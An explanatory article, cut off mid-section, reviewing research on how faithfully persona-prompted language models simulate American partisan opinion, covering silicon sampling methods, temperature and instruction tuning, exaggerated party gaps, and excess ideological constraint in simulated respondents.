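# How faithfully language models simulate partisan and polarised opinions when given personas

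## What does it mean for a language model to answer as a partisan?

A language model is a computer program that predicts what text is likely to follow a given passage. Its training material includes a great deal of political writing, and researchers and pollsters have begun to use such models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They write a description of a person, called a persona prompt, add a survey question, and treat the output as that person's answer. Using many such answers in place of a human sample is called silicon sampling, a term that Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced in *Out of One, Many* (2022). The method is appealing partly because it is cheap. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) produced 5,441 answers in an hour for 70 US cents.

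A partisan is someone who identifies with a political party, and most of the research concerns American Democrats and Republicans. To judge a simulated Republican, researchers need to know what real Republicans think. They learn much of this from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters around presidential elections, and from the survey panels of the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation.

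### From a survey record to an answer

Researchers usually start with the survey record of one real respondent. To predict votes, Argyle and colleagues took up to ten items from each ANES record, including race, age, party, ideology, church attendance and feelings about the American flag. They used a template to turn each item into a first-person sentence ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and joined the sentences into a backstory, leaving out any item the respondent had skipped.

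Newer prompts tend to state the task openly. The one in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model that it is simulating a survey respondent in a given country and year, lists the person's attributes, and demands a brief reason plus the number of one answer option. A simple prompt in this manner, with its question, might read:

> You are a 45-year-old white woman living in Ohio. You have some college education and go to church most weeks. You are a conservative and a strong Republican. On a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), how do you feel about the Democratic Party? Reply with one number.

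This question is a feeling thermometer, a standard item in the ANES. Ratings above 50 indicate warmth towards a group, ratings below 50 indicate coldness, and 50 is neutral.

Researchers collect the answer in two main ways. They can let the model write and record its answer, which counts as one random draw, or they can directly read the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. Argyle and colleagues used the second method. They ended their prompt about the 2016 election with "In 2016, I voted for", added up the probabilities of "Trump", "Donald", "Republican" and similar words, did the same for Hillary Clinton, and rescaled the two totals to sum to one. They counted anything above 0.5 for Trump as a Trump vote.

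Two studies with the same model and the same personas can disagree because they collected the answers differently. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods across 32 million simulated answers to American and German surveys. Reading the probability of the first word did badly with small models, and the answers often changed when the researchers reversed or relabelled the options. Forcing the model to pick one listed option was generally best for matching individuals, while having it state a probability for every option was better for matching the distribution of answers in a group.

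### Temperature, instruction tuning and the spread of answers

When a model writes, a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The model gives each candidate word *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and produces that word with probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose a persona opposes a policy with probability 70% at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 the figure rises to 84%, at *T* = 2 it falls to 60%, and near zero the persona opposes the policy every time. When Argyle and colleagues set the temperature to 0.001 and had their model fill in respondents' race, it made all of them white.

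Raising the temperature mostly fails to make current chat models' overly uniform answers more varied, probably because of instruction tuning. Developers take a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and train it further on example instructions and ratings of its answers. This makes it a usable assistant but also tends to concentrate its probability on a single reply. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, put the same survey question to the same persona 50 times, using OpenAI's GPT-4o at temperature 1. In 57% of persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. On some artificial tasks, the gap between the top two scores exceeded 14, so recovering a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, while the interface allows at most 2.

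The same model did much better when Jang and colleagues asked it to describe the public's answers in percentages. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match Pew's results. The error was 0.46 for the pooled personas and 0.22 for the description, so the model had information about public opinion that was missing from its personas' answers.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in three pairs of base and tuned models. The base models' simulated answers were closer to Pew's, while the tuned models repeated much the same wording even at temperature 1.5 and made social and political groups differ about twice as much as they really do. However, in *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human behaviour, tuned models were more accurate than base models on questions where people largely agree, though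 less accurate on questions that divide them.

Other tests of temperature point the same way:

- *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that lowering it worsens the match with human answers.
- In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), raising it widened the answers of a persona-prompted model, but they stayed too narrow and more of them were invalid.
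- In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), three settings gave nearly the same averages and spreads.

Tuning is probably not the whole explanation. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) includes a random forest, a statistical predictor that uses no language model. Its answers also varied too little, keeping 72% of the human variance, compared with 67–85% for the language models. Any method that guesses a person's opinion from a few facts will drift towards the typical answer. If 70% of people with a certain profile oppose a policy, "oppose" is the best guess for each of them, but a simulation that guesses it every time will show unanimous opposition instead of a 70/30 split.

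### The first silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, contained many slants rather than the single one people usually discussed. They thought each resembled the slant of some human group, and that a suitable backstory could bring out the right one. They named this property algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human subgroups.

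Their method also addresses an obvious objection, that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. The researcher takes the mix of backstories *b* from a representative survey and only the answers from the model:

*P*(vote) = Σ_b *P*_model(vote | *b*) × *P*_ANES(*b*).

This corrects the mix of people but not a model's errors about how a given kind of person votes, so they compared GPT-3's votes with those of the matching ANES respondents. The correlations in the table are tetrachoric, a type meant for pairs of yes/no variables, where 1 is perfect correspondence and 0 is none.

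| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican vote, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Republican vote, ANES | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Correlation, all respondents | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Correlation, strong partisans | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correlation, weak partisans | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Correlation, independents | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

These were striking results for their time, and GPT-3's training text ended before the 2020 election. But most of the backstories stated the person's party and ideology, which are enough for anyone to guess most votes. For independents, who offer no such clue, the correspondence was weak, and in 2020 it was almost absent. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find this group hard to predict. The year with the highest overall correlation also had the largest error in the vote share, six points in Trump's favour, so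 a high correlation does not guarantee accurate percentages.

The next influential study asked a broader question. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 Pew questions and compared the answers of nine models with those of 60 American demographic groups. For a question with *N* ordered options, their score was

1 − *W* / (*N* − 1),

where *W*, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the scale that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always gives the next option scores 0.67 and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

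Without a persona, every model's opinions were further from the general public's than those of any of the 60 groups were. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. One model tuned on human feedback, text-davinci-003, typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option. Santurkar and colleagues then tried personas for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They supplied the identity as an earlier survey answer, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend, and kept whichever worked best for each question. Even with that generous rule, the gains were modest. They were also about equal across groups, so a model that had represented some groups worse than others still did.

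Those models are long obsolete, but the evidence remains mixed. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) finds that samples from the much newer GPT-5.4 still diverge meaningfully from human ones. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies in which simulations were faithful for some outcomes but not others.

### Three meanings of polarisation

People use the word "polarisation" for at least three different things, and a simulation can get one right and another wrong.

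The most familiar form of polarisation is the distance between the parties on issues. Its simplest measure is the party gap, the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' average answers to a question.

Affective polarisation is warmth towards one's own party combined with dislike of the other. Researchers usually measure it with feeling thermometers, subtracting a person's rating of the opposing party (the outgroup) from their rating of their own (the ingroup). In the 2012 ANES, the average difference among partisans was about 47 degrees.

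Constraint is how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others. When constraint is high, someone's view of gun laws is a good predictor of their view of taxes.

If every Democrat in a country answered 3 and every Republican answered 4 on every seven-point policy question, the party gap would be only one point. Constraint would still be perfect, because a person's answer to one question would predict their answers to all the others. These policy answers would not show whether the two sides detest each other or get along well.

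### Four levels of fidelity

A claim that a model "reproduces public opinion" can likewise mean several things. The least demanding is that it gets the **overall percentages** right. A harder test is whether it also gets them right within **party subgroups**. Here is an invented public of 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, with a simulation of it:

| In favour of a policy | Real public | Simulated public |
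|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 400 (80%) | 500 (100%) |
| Republicans | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) |
| Everyone | 600 (60%) | 600 (60%) |

The totals agree exactly. But the simulated party gap is 80 points, twice the real one, and the two errors cancel in the total.

An accurate vote total is weak evidence that the simulated voters behind it are realistic. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 personas whose attributes were drawn at random from the ANES distributions, not copied from actual respondents. Over ten runs, an average of 57.4% of the personas chose Joe Biden in 2020, compared with 58.9% of ANES respondents. Personas based on real individual records did slightly worse, at 55.6%. But when they simulated each party separately, 99.96% of Democrats voted for Biden and 99.22% of Republicans voted for Trump, a more lopsided split than among the real partisans in the survey.

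Adding personas does not reliably make the answers more accurate, either. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two fairly small models profiles of American respondents from the World Values Survey and compared the answers with those the models gave without a profile. The profiles did not clearly improve overall agreement with the real respondents. Agreement hardly changed on most questions, but it was considerably worse on a few questions and for some underrepresented subgroups.

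Next is the **pattern of answers within individuals**, which is what constraint describes. If half of a party favours stricter gun laws and half favours higher taxes, the party's percentages are the same whether these are the same people or two groups that overlap only by chance. Argyle and colleagues tested such patterns by giving GPT-3 eleven of a respondent's answers and asking it to predict the twelfth. They measured association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. The association between party and vote was 0.48 among real respondents and 0.37 with GPT-3's votes; for churchgoing and ideology, the figures were 0.28 and 0.12. The average difference across all pairs was small. However, this was a fairly gentle test, because GPT-3 had eleven real answers for each person, rather than a few lines of description from which to answer a whole questionnaire.

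The last level is **change over time**. The earlier levels concern static fidelity, which is how well simulated opinions match human ones at a single moment. Dynamic fidelity is how well the changes in those opinions match after the same information or discussion. Suppose support for a policy among real Democrats falls from 80% to 65% after a report on its cost, while support among simulated Democrats stays at 80%. The simulated figure was correct before the report but is 15 points too high after it. A single survey can't detect this failure, because a persona whose answers change in response to arguments and one that always repeats its party's position may give the same first answer.

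## Are simulated Democrats and Republicans further apart than real ones?

In most comparisons, simulated Democrats and Republicans disagree with each other more than real ones do, and they tend to rate the opposing side more coldly. Simulated members of the same party also tend to have opinions that are too similar. Party averages can't show this, so researchers need to measure the variation within each party as well as the gap between them.

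### Measuring the distance between parties

Variance is the average squared distance between people's answers and the overall mean. The share explained by party is the part that comes from the difference between the parties' averages, and the rest comes from disagreement within each party. Party would explain 100% of the variance if all Democrats answered 3 and all Republicans answered 5, and none if the two parties had the same average.

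For two parties of equal size, with a gap of *g* and a standard deviation of *s* within each party,

share explained = (*g*/2)² / [(*g*/2)² + *s*²].

Here is an invented example on a scale from 1 (most liberal) to 7 (most conservative):

| | Real public | Simulated public |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' mean | 3 | 2.2 |
| Republicans' mean | 5 | 5.8 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 1.5 | 0.75 |
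| Party gap | 2 | 3.6 |
| Variance explained by party | 31% | 85% |

The simulated gap is 1.8 times the real one, while the share of variance explained by party is almost three times as large. The wider gap alone would have raised that share to 59%, and halving the spread within each party alone would have raised it to 64%.

If the answers within each party follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen real Republican is more liberal than a randomly chosen real Democrat about one time in six. In the simulation, this happens about one time in 3,000. A campaign that used the simulation to look for Republicans with liberal views on this issue would find almost none.

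### The first major warning

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could stand in for ANES respondents. They wrote a persona prompt for each of 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 surveys, giving the year and the person's demographics, party, ideology, voter registration and interest in politics. GPT-3.5 then used feeling thermometers to rate 16 groups, including the parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims and immigrants. Repeating this 30 times per person produced more than 3.6 million ratings.

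Each overall simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human average, and the groups came in roughly the right order of popularity. But being within one standard deviation is a lenient test, because a standard deviation describes how much individuals differ, and the average of a large survey is much more precise than that. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) applied a stricter test to the same simulated ratings. It treated them as real answers and calculated confidence intervals, which are meant to contain the true average most of the time but did so in only 3% of cases.

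The errors were easier to see within parties. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme, especially Black Republicans. The ratings were often off by 10 to 20 points on the 100-point scale. Bisbee and colleagues concluded that anyone relying on them would think American society is more hostile than it is.

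The ratings also varied too little. Among real partisans in 2016 and 2020, affective polarisation was on average 7.8 points higher than in 2012, with a standard deviation of 31.4. Among the simulated partisans, the increase was 12.5 points and the standard deviation only 16.1. So the average was less than five points too high, but the spread was about half what it should have been. (The excess depends on the prompt. It was 15 points in Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, where the personas also listed groups and politicians that the respondent loved or hated.)

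Researchers who use simulated answers to plan a real survey may recruit too few people. For a 99% chance of detecting the rise in affective polarisation since 2012, a calculation based on the simulated data gives a sample of 33 partisans, while one based on the human data gives roughly 300.

Bisbee and colleagues then used regressions to estimate how each characteristic, such as age or party, relates to a rating when the others are held constant. 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of those that differed had the opposite sign. The coefficients for ideology were fairly accurate, but party was too strongly associated with the ratings. When they removed the demographics from the prompt and kept only the political details, the average error hardly changed. When they kept only the demographics, the error rose sharply for politically charged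 groups such as the parties, gays and lesbians, and Muslims.

Finally, they ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were close to April's, but by July OpenAI had updated the model, and the ratings were noticeably less extreme, with the coldest ones rising most. This is a problem for replication, and means that a figure for how much "ChatGPT" exaggerates partisanship applies only to one version of it.

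### More models, more issues

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested newer models than GPT-3.5 and used policy questions instead of thermometers. It covered about 30 models, from small ones that run on a laptop to GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. The 30 questions came from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a survey with over 17,000 respondents, and dealt with abortion, guns, immigration, health care, trade and the environment.

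Claude 3 Haiku was the best model at predicting individuals, matching 72% of their answers. It made about a third fewer errors than always guessing the majority opinion would. Predictions were more accurate when the models' reported confidence was high. Gemma 3 12B, for example, was right 69% of the time overall and 83% of the time on the third of answers where its reported confidence was high.

For the public as a whole, the best models typically came within about seven percentage points of the real level of support. Their errors within parties were much larger, as these four models show:

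| Median error, in percentage points | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.5 | 9.6 | 27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 19.0 |

If a model exaggerates the views of both Democrats and Republicans, its errors for the two parties can cancel out in the national figure, as in the invented example in the previous section.

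Shor and colleagues also combined each respondent's answers into a single position on a left–right scale, for both real and simulated respondents. In 26 of 27 models, the simulated parties were further apart than the real ones, and in the median model the distance was about three times the real one. Part of the reason is probably that consistent answers produce extreme positions on such a scale. Someone who takes their party's side on all 30 issues is placed at one end, even if each answer is common. Larger models did worse. The median excess distance was 120% among small models and over 260% among both the largest local models and the commercial cloud models.

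The models' answers depended heavily on the respondent's stated party on every issue. This should make them least reliable for people whose other characteristics are associated with the other party's views, and the results for Black Republicans partly support this. GPT-3.5's average error for this group was 27 points, slightly lower than for white Republicans. But it correctly predicted which side the majority took on only half the issues, compared with 83% for white Republicans. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so the human figures are imprecise.

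The answers also varied with the order of the facts in each persona. Shor and colleagues shuffled the facts in 200 personas 100 times, and GPT-3.5's estimate of support for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. The range was smaller on most other questions, but at least six points on all 30. Differences of a few points between two simulations may therefore mean very little.

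More capable models still exaggerate the gap between parties. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found simulated party gaps 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as the human ones. The widest came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the only frontier model they tested. However, GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the other models answered them separately, so the procedure may partly explain its wider gap.

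### People exaggerate too

Real partisans also overestimate how extreme the other side is. One explanation is the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s. People judge a group by the features that distinguish it from other groups, even if most of its members lack them. Suppose 10% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats choose the most conservative answer to a question. Because that answer is ten times as common among Republicans, people easily come to see it as the Republican view, even though 90% of Republicans chose something else.

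A stereotype of this kind has a kernel of truth, because it exaggerates a difference that really exists. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether language models do the same. They used ten ANES questions on which people had placed both themselves and the two parties, mostly on seven-point scales. They then had six models place the parties on the same scales. To measure exaggeration, they used this equation, here for Republicans:

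perceived mean = real mean + γ × (real Republican mean − real Democratic mean).

A γ of 0 means the perception is accurate, and a γ of 1 means the perceived Republican position is too conservative by the full gap between the real parties. The average γ across questions was 0.44 for the human respondents. For the models it ranged from 0.59 (Llama 3 8B) to 1.66 (GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro), with GPT-4 at 0.89. In the earlier example, where the real means are 3 and 5, people would place Republicans at about 5.9 and GPT-4 at about 6.8. These averages are rough, since γ varied a lot between questions.

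The same tendency appeared in answers to a questionnaire about moral values. Real Republicans put more weight than Democrats on loyalty and authority, and most of the models overstated how much Republicans value them. The models only slightly distorted how much Republicans care about harm.

It is debatable how much of this exaggeration is error. The ANES question is about "the Democratic Party", which may bring to mind its politicians and platform, but the correct answer in this analysis is the average position of ordinary Democrats. If politicians are further apart than voters, an answer that is too extreme for voters might still describe the party accurately. But the same ambiguity affects the human guesses, so it doesn't readily explain why the models exaggerated more than people did.

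Jeoung and colleagues also tried to correct the models by putting a warning about the heuristic before each question. On an index of stereotyping, where the real survey answers scored 18, the warning cut GPT-4's score from 115 to 27 but raised Llama 3 8B's from 11 to 17.

These models described the parties without adopting a persona. Jang and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found that GPT-4o described the general public's opinions more accurately than its personas reproduced them. But Jeoung and colleagues' results suggest that descriptions of the parties can also be exaggerated, so replacing personas with direct estimates would not necessarily remove the exaggeration.

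### Is one party caricatured more?

Several studies suggest that models represent Republicans less well:

- In every model that Shor and colleagues compared by party, the median error on policy questions was larger for Republicans than for Democrats.
- In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), which used base models, Republican personas matched human answers less closely in most settings.
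- In *CoMPosT* (2023), an early method for measuring caricature in simulated writing, Republican personas produced more exaggerated Twitter posts on average.

One possible reason is that many models lean left by default. Bisbee and colleagues found that when ChatGPT answered as an "average" citizen, its answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'.

Other results suggest that models distort Democrats more. The extremity that Bisbee and colleagues found was most visible among simulated Democrats. On Shor and colleagues' left–right scale, errors were larger for Democrats in 18 of 27 models. Jeoung and colleagues estimated how strongly each party's most distinctive answers distorted the models' placements. On the ANES questions, this distortion was greater for Democrats in all six models, though the estimates were very noisy. Even in *CoMPosT*, Democratic personas were relatively exaggerated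 when the topic was race.

Some of this conflict arises because a simulation can be inaccurate without exaggerating partisan views. Suppose 60% of real Republicans oppose a policy. A simulation in which 90% oppose it makes Republicans too uniform, while one in which 30% oppose it makes them too liberal, but both are off by 30 points. Shor and colleagues' median errors don't distinguish between the two, so they are good evidence that models predict Republicans' policy views less accurately but weak evidence that models caricature them more.

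Michailidis and colleagues provide a further reason for caution. When they gave personas full political profiles, both parties were equally reluctant to follow opponents on social media. After they removed the most explicitly partisan statements, 46% of Democratic personas and 22% of Republican ones were willing to follow an opponent. The lower Republican figure may not be a caricature, because a study of real Twitter users during the 2012 election found that 33% of liberals and 20% of conservatives followed someone on the other side. By that measure, the Democratic personas were further from reality. But a field experiment found that real Democrats and Republicans favour their own side about equally, which would make the difference between the personas itself a mistake.

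The party label may also affect some personas more than others. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) measured how far personas' answers moved after a briefing. Switching the label changed this movement by 0.38 points for personas with typically Democratic demographics and by 0.13 for those with typically Republican ones. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that models are less accurate about Republicans on policy, but no consistent evidence that they caricature one party more.

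### Could models have learned it from text?

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) gives two explanations for why simulated groups are too uniform, and both could also account for the wide party gap. The first is that the training text is unrepresentative, because some people have far more opportunity to publish their opinions than others and some opinions spread more widely. If committed partisans write most of the political text, or if articles about the parties focus on their disagreements, a model could learn the text perfectly and still exaggerate the gap.

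The second explanation is that training rewards the most common answer, because it is the best guess for any one member of a group. If 60% of a group holds an opinion, a model that gives it 60% of the time will match a random member 52% of the time, while one that always gives it will match 60% of the time. A model trained to be right as often as possible would therefore always give the majority opinion.

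This could turn a small party difference into a large one. If 60% of Democrats support a policy and 60% of Republicans oppose it, the real gap is 20 points. A model that always gives each party's majority opinion produces a gap of 100 points, even if it learned from perfectly representative text. The same rule would erase other differences. If 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support a policy, all the personas will support it, and the real gap of 30 points will disappear. So if this explanation is right, models should exaggerate the gap when the two majorities disagree and understate it when they agree.

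Li and colleagues think the second explanation is plausible and neglected. But it doesn't fit the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The usual objective at that stage gives the best score to probabilities that match the real frequencies. If 60% of the relevant passages express an opinion, the model should give that opinion a probability of 60%. Instruction tuning is a more likely cause, which fits Grief-Albert and colleagues' finding that tuned models simulated survey answers less accurately than base models and exaggerated the differences between groups.

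Still, Bisbee and colleagues got milder ratings from the updated ChatGPT in July 2023, which suggests that later changes to a model can also reduce exaggeration. Most likely, models learn from text roughly which way the parties differ, perhaps already in exaggerated form, and tuning then often widens the gap. A good test would be to compare base and tuned versions of the same model. If tuning favours majority answers, the tuned version should show smaller party gaps than the base version on issues where most Democrats and most Republicans agree, and larger gaps on issues that split the parties.

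## Do simulated partisans hold mixed views, as real people do?

Simulated partisans hold mixed views much less often than real people do. A real Democrat may want stricter climate policy and lower taxes, while a simulated one tends to take the party's side on both. As a result, opinions on unrelated issues are too strongly correlated across a simulated public.

### How connected are real people's opinions?

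The political scientist Philip Converse argued in his classic essay *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) that most citizens' opinions are only loosely connected. Politicians and party activists tend to have a consistent ideology, so their view of one issue is a good guide to their views of others. Most other people form opinions issue by issue, and the exceptions are mainly those who follow politics closely.

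*Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008) found that, in ANES data from 1972 to 2004, people's opinions came to match their party substantially more closely. It found little evidence of an increase in constraint, meaning how closely people's opinions on different issues match each other.

Americans' views may have become more consistent since Converse's research. Interviews in the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication* describe a public far more ideological than the one he studied. A simulation could therefore look too consistent just because researchers compared it with an old survey.

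People can also hold consistent opinions without deriving one from another. Coppock and Green (2022) distinguish static constraint, which is how well opinions go together at one moment, from dynamic constraint, which is whether changing one opinion also changes others. A single survey can measure only static constraint. Coppock and Green found a lack of dynamic constraint even among political elites, and one of their experiments suggests that elites may be consistent partly because others criticise them when they are not.

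### Measuring constraint

The simplest measure is the correlation between answers to two questions, which runs from −1 to 1. Its sign often depends only on how the researchers worded the questions, so they usually average the absolute value over many pairs of questions.

Another measure comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of answers that accounts for the most variation between people. This combination, called the first principal component, often resembles a left–right scale in political surveys. The larger its share of the variance, the closer the public is to differing along a single dimension.

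The participation ratio turns the same analysis into an effective number of dimensions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the successive components, then

participation ratio = (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ².

With 15 questions, the ratio is 15 if the answers are all uncorrelated and 1 if they all move together perfectly. For two questions with correlation *r*, the components have variances 1 + *r* and 1 − *r*, and the formula simplifies to 2 / (1 + *r*²):

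| Correlation between two questions | Share of first component | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.92 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 1.22 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the second question adds little to what the first already reveals about a person.

An exaggerated party gap is enough to raise these correlations. Suppose party explains 10% of the variance on each of two issues, and opinions on the two are unrelated within each party. The correlation between the issues is then 0.10. If a simulation raises party's share to 40%, the correlation rises to 0.40. The wide party gaps described in the previous section therefore produce some excess constraint.

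### Three surveys and three model families

Bang and colleagues measured constraint in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. Each persona consisted of a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The respondents came from three American surveys:

- an online survey of 622 people, from a study published in 2018, with 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes
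- the 2024 General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running national survey, from which they took 856 people and 12 questions on subjects such as redistribution, guns, abortion and civil liberties
- a survey in which 1,284 people gave their views on federal spending in five areas.

The table shows the simulated figures as multiples of the human ones, so 1 is a perfect match. The last row compares two separate samples of real people.

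| | Correlation between unrelated issues | Variance explained by party | Spread within parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, online survey | 1.73 | 3.18 | 0.91 |
| Qwen, GSS | 2.36 | 2.46 | 0.83 |
| Qwen, spending survey | 1.58 | 2.74 | 0.87 |
| Gemma, online survey | 2.80 | 4.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma, GSS | 3.23 | 3.21 | 0.63 |
| Gemma, spending survey | 2.04 | 3.70 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, online survey | 4.65 | 7.56 | 0.41 |
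| Real people, second sample | 0.98–1.08 | 1.01–1.20 | 1.00–1.04 |

The simulated public was too consistent in all seven comparisons. Correlations between opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were about 1.6 to 4.6 times as high as among real people, and party explained about 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variance in opinions. Correlations between questions on the same subject were inflated less (1.2 to 2.4 times as high), since real people's answers to such questions are already correlated.

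Outdated human data can't explain this. Both Qwen and Gemma overstated the correlations more on the 2024 GSS than on the older online survey.

GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure, though Bang and colleagues tested it on only one survey. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may partly explain this result, as well as its party gap. But the other two models were also too consistent, though they did not answer this way.

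The wide party gap doesn't fully explain the excess correlation between opinions either. Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers to match the real percentages within each party, which removed the excess gap. On the online survey, Qwen's unrelated opinions were still 1.21 times as correlated as real people's, and Gemma's were 2.03 times as correlated. Simulated members of the same party therefore differ too predictably. A Republican persona that is more conservative than its fellow Republicans on one issue is too likely to be more conservative on the others.

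A realistic simulation should still keep some consistency within parties, because real people's opinions are connected in ways that their party doesn't explain. When Bang and colleagues drew each answer at random from the real percentages for the respondent's party, without using a language model, the correlations were only half the human level.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested a much larger set of models and found substantially higher constraint among personas than among people. They compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 GSS on 52 attitude questions. They measured constraint by the first principal component's share of the variance and by effective dependence, which summarises all the correlations using the determinant of their matrix. (For two questions the determinant is 1 − *r*², so it falls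 from 1 to 0 as the correlation strengthens.)

Barrie and Cerina then controlled for the traits listed in the personas, which reduced constraint far more for the models than for people. Much more of the models' consistency therefore came from those traits. This fits Bang and colleagues' result, because matching the percentages for each party leaves the influence of every other trait in place. The models also overemphasised the main dimension of opinion and missed weaker patterns, which might include a tendency for some people to be left-wing on the economy but conservative on abortion.

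### Added randomness can hide the problem

An obvious remedy is to make the answers more random, for example by raising the temperature. This does lower the correlations, but it can make each persona unstable. Researchers check for this with test-retest reliability, which is how closely answers agree when the same respondent answers the same question twice. If two questions are equally reliable and their random errors are unrelated,

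observed correlation = correlation between stable opinions × reliability.

Suppose the stable opinions of a set of personas correlate at 0.5, which is far too high, but their reliability is only 0.4. The observed correlation is then 0.2, which might match the human figure even though the personas' answers vary at random.

Something similar happened with Qwen. The online survey was useful here because most respondents answered the questions again ten days later. Bang and colleagues tried several common remedies, choosing the settings that worked best on a separate part of the survey. They then reversed the effect of the randomness by concentrating each persona's probability on its most likely answers, which they call sharpening. All figures in the table are multiples of the human level, after adjustment to each party's real percentages.

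| Qwen persona | Correlation between unrelated issues | Reliability | Correlation after sharpening | Reliability after sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.66 | 0.94 |
| With instruction to allow for mixed views | 1.06 | 0.44 | 1.59 | 0.93 |
| With first-person backstory | 0.86 | 0.33 | 1.86 | 0.95 |
| With life story | 1.02 | 0.43 | 1.65 | 0.99 |

The remedies brought the correlations close to the human level, but the personas' answers were less than half as reliable as people's. Once the answers were about as stable as people's, the correlations again exceeded the human level.

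In a survey that questions the same people twice, such instability would look like real opinion change. Over the ten days, people switched sides of the scale in 8.1% of cases. With the various remedies, Qwen's personas did so in 14.9–18.1% of cases, although nothing had happened to change their opinions.

This trade-off was mainly a problem for Qwen. Gemma's answers were about as reliable as people's, and GPT-6.1-Sol's were at least as reliable. Raising the temperature changed little for Gemma, and its unrelated opinions were still 1.92 times as correlated as people's. Both models were stable from one answer to the next but too consistent across issues.

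Asking for variety did not work well either. The instruction in the table told the model that real people often depart from their party's line. Before any adjustment of the answers, it lowered the correlations between unrelated issues by at most about 15%, and for GPT-6.1-Sol they were still 4.1 times the human level. It also made personas from the same party even more alike in every model and survey. With Gemma, every persona gave the same answer about whether an atheist should be allowed to teach. The instruction probably pushed the personas in a similar direction instead of making them differ from one another. Bang and colleagues' own method instead gives each persona lasting disagreements with its party.

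### Excess constraint without party labels

These results might be peculiar to American politics, or to prompts that state a party. *Answering the persona, not the person* tests this well, because its personas were European and had no party label. Suchecki and Florès built one persona from each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed the respondent's country, nine facts about their life, such as age, education and health, and their answers about 21 personal values, such as following traditions or caring for nature.

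Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions about trust, politics, immigration, redistribution, authority, climate, religion and life satisfaction. Each question went to the model separately, so a persona's earlier answers could not influence its later ones.

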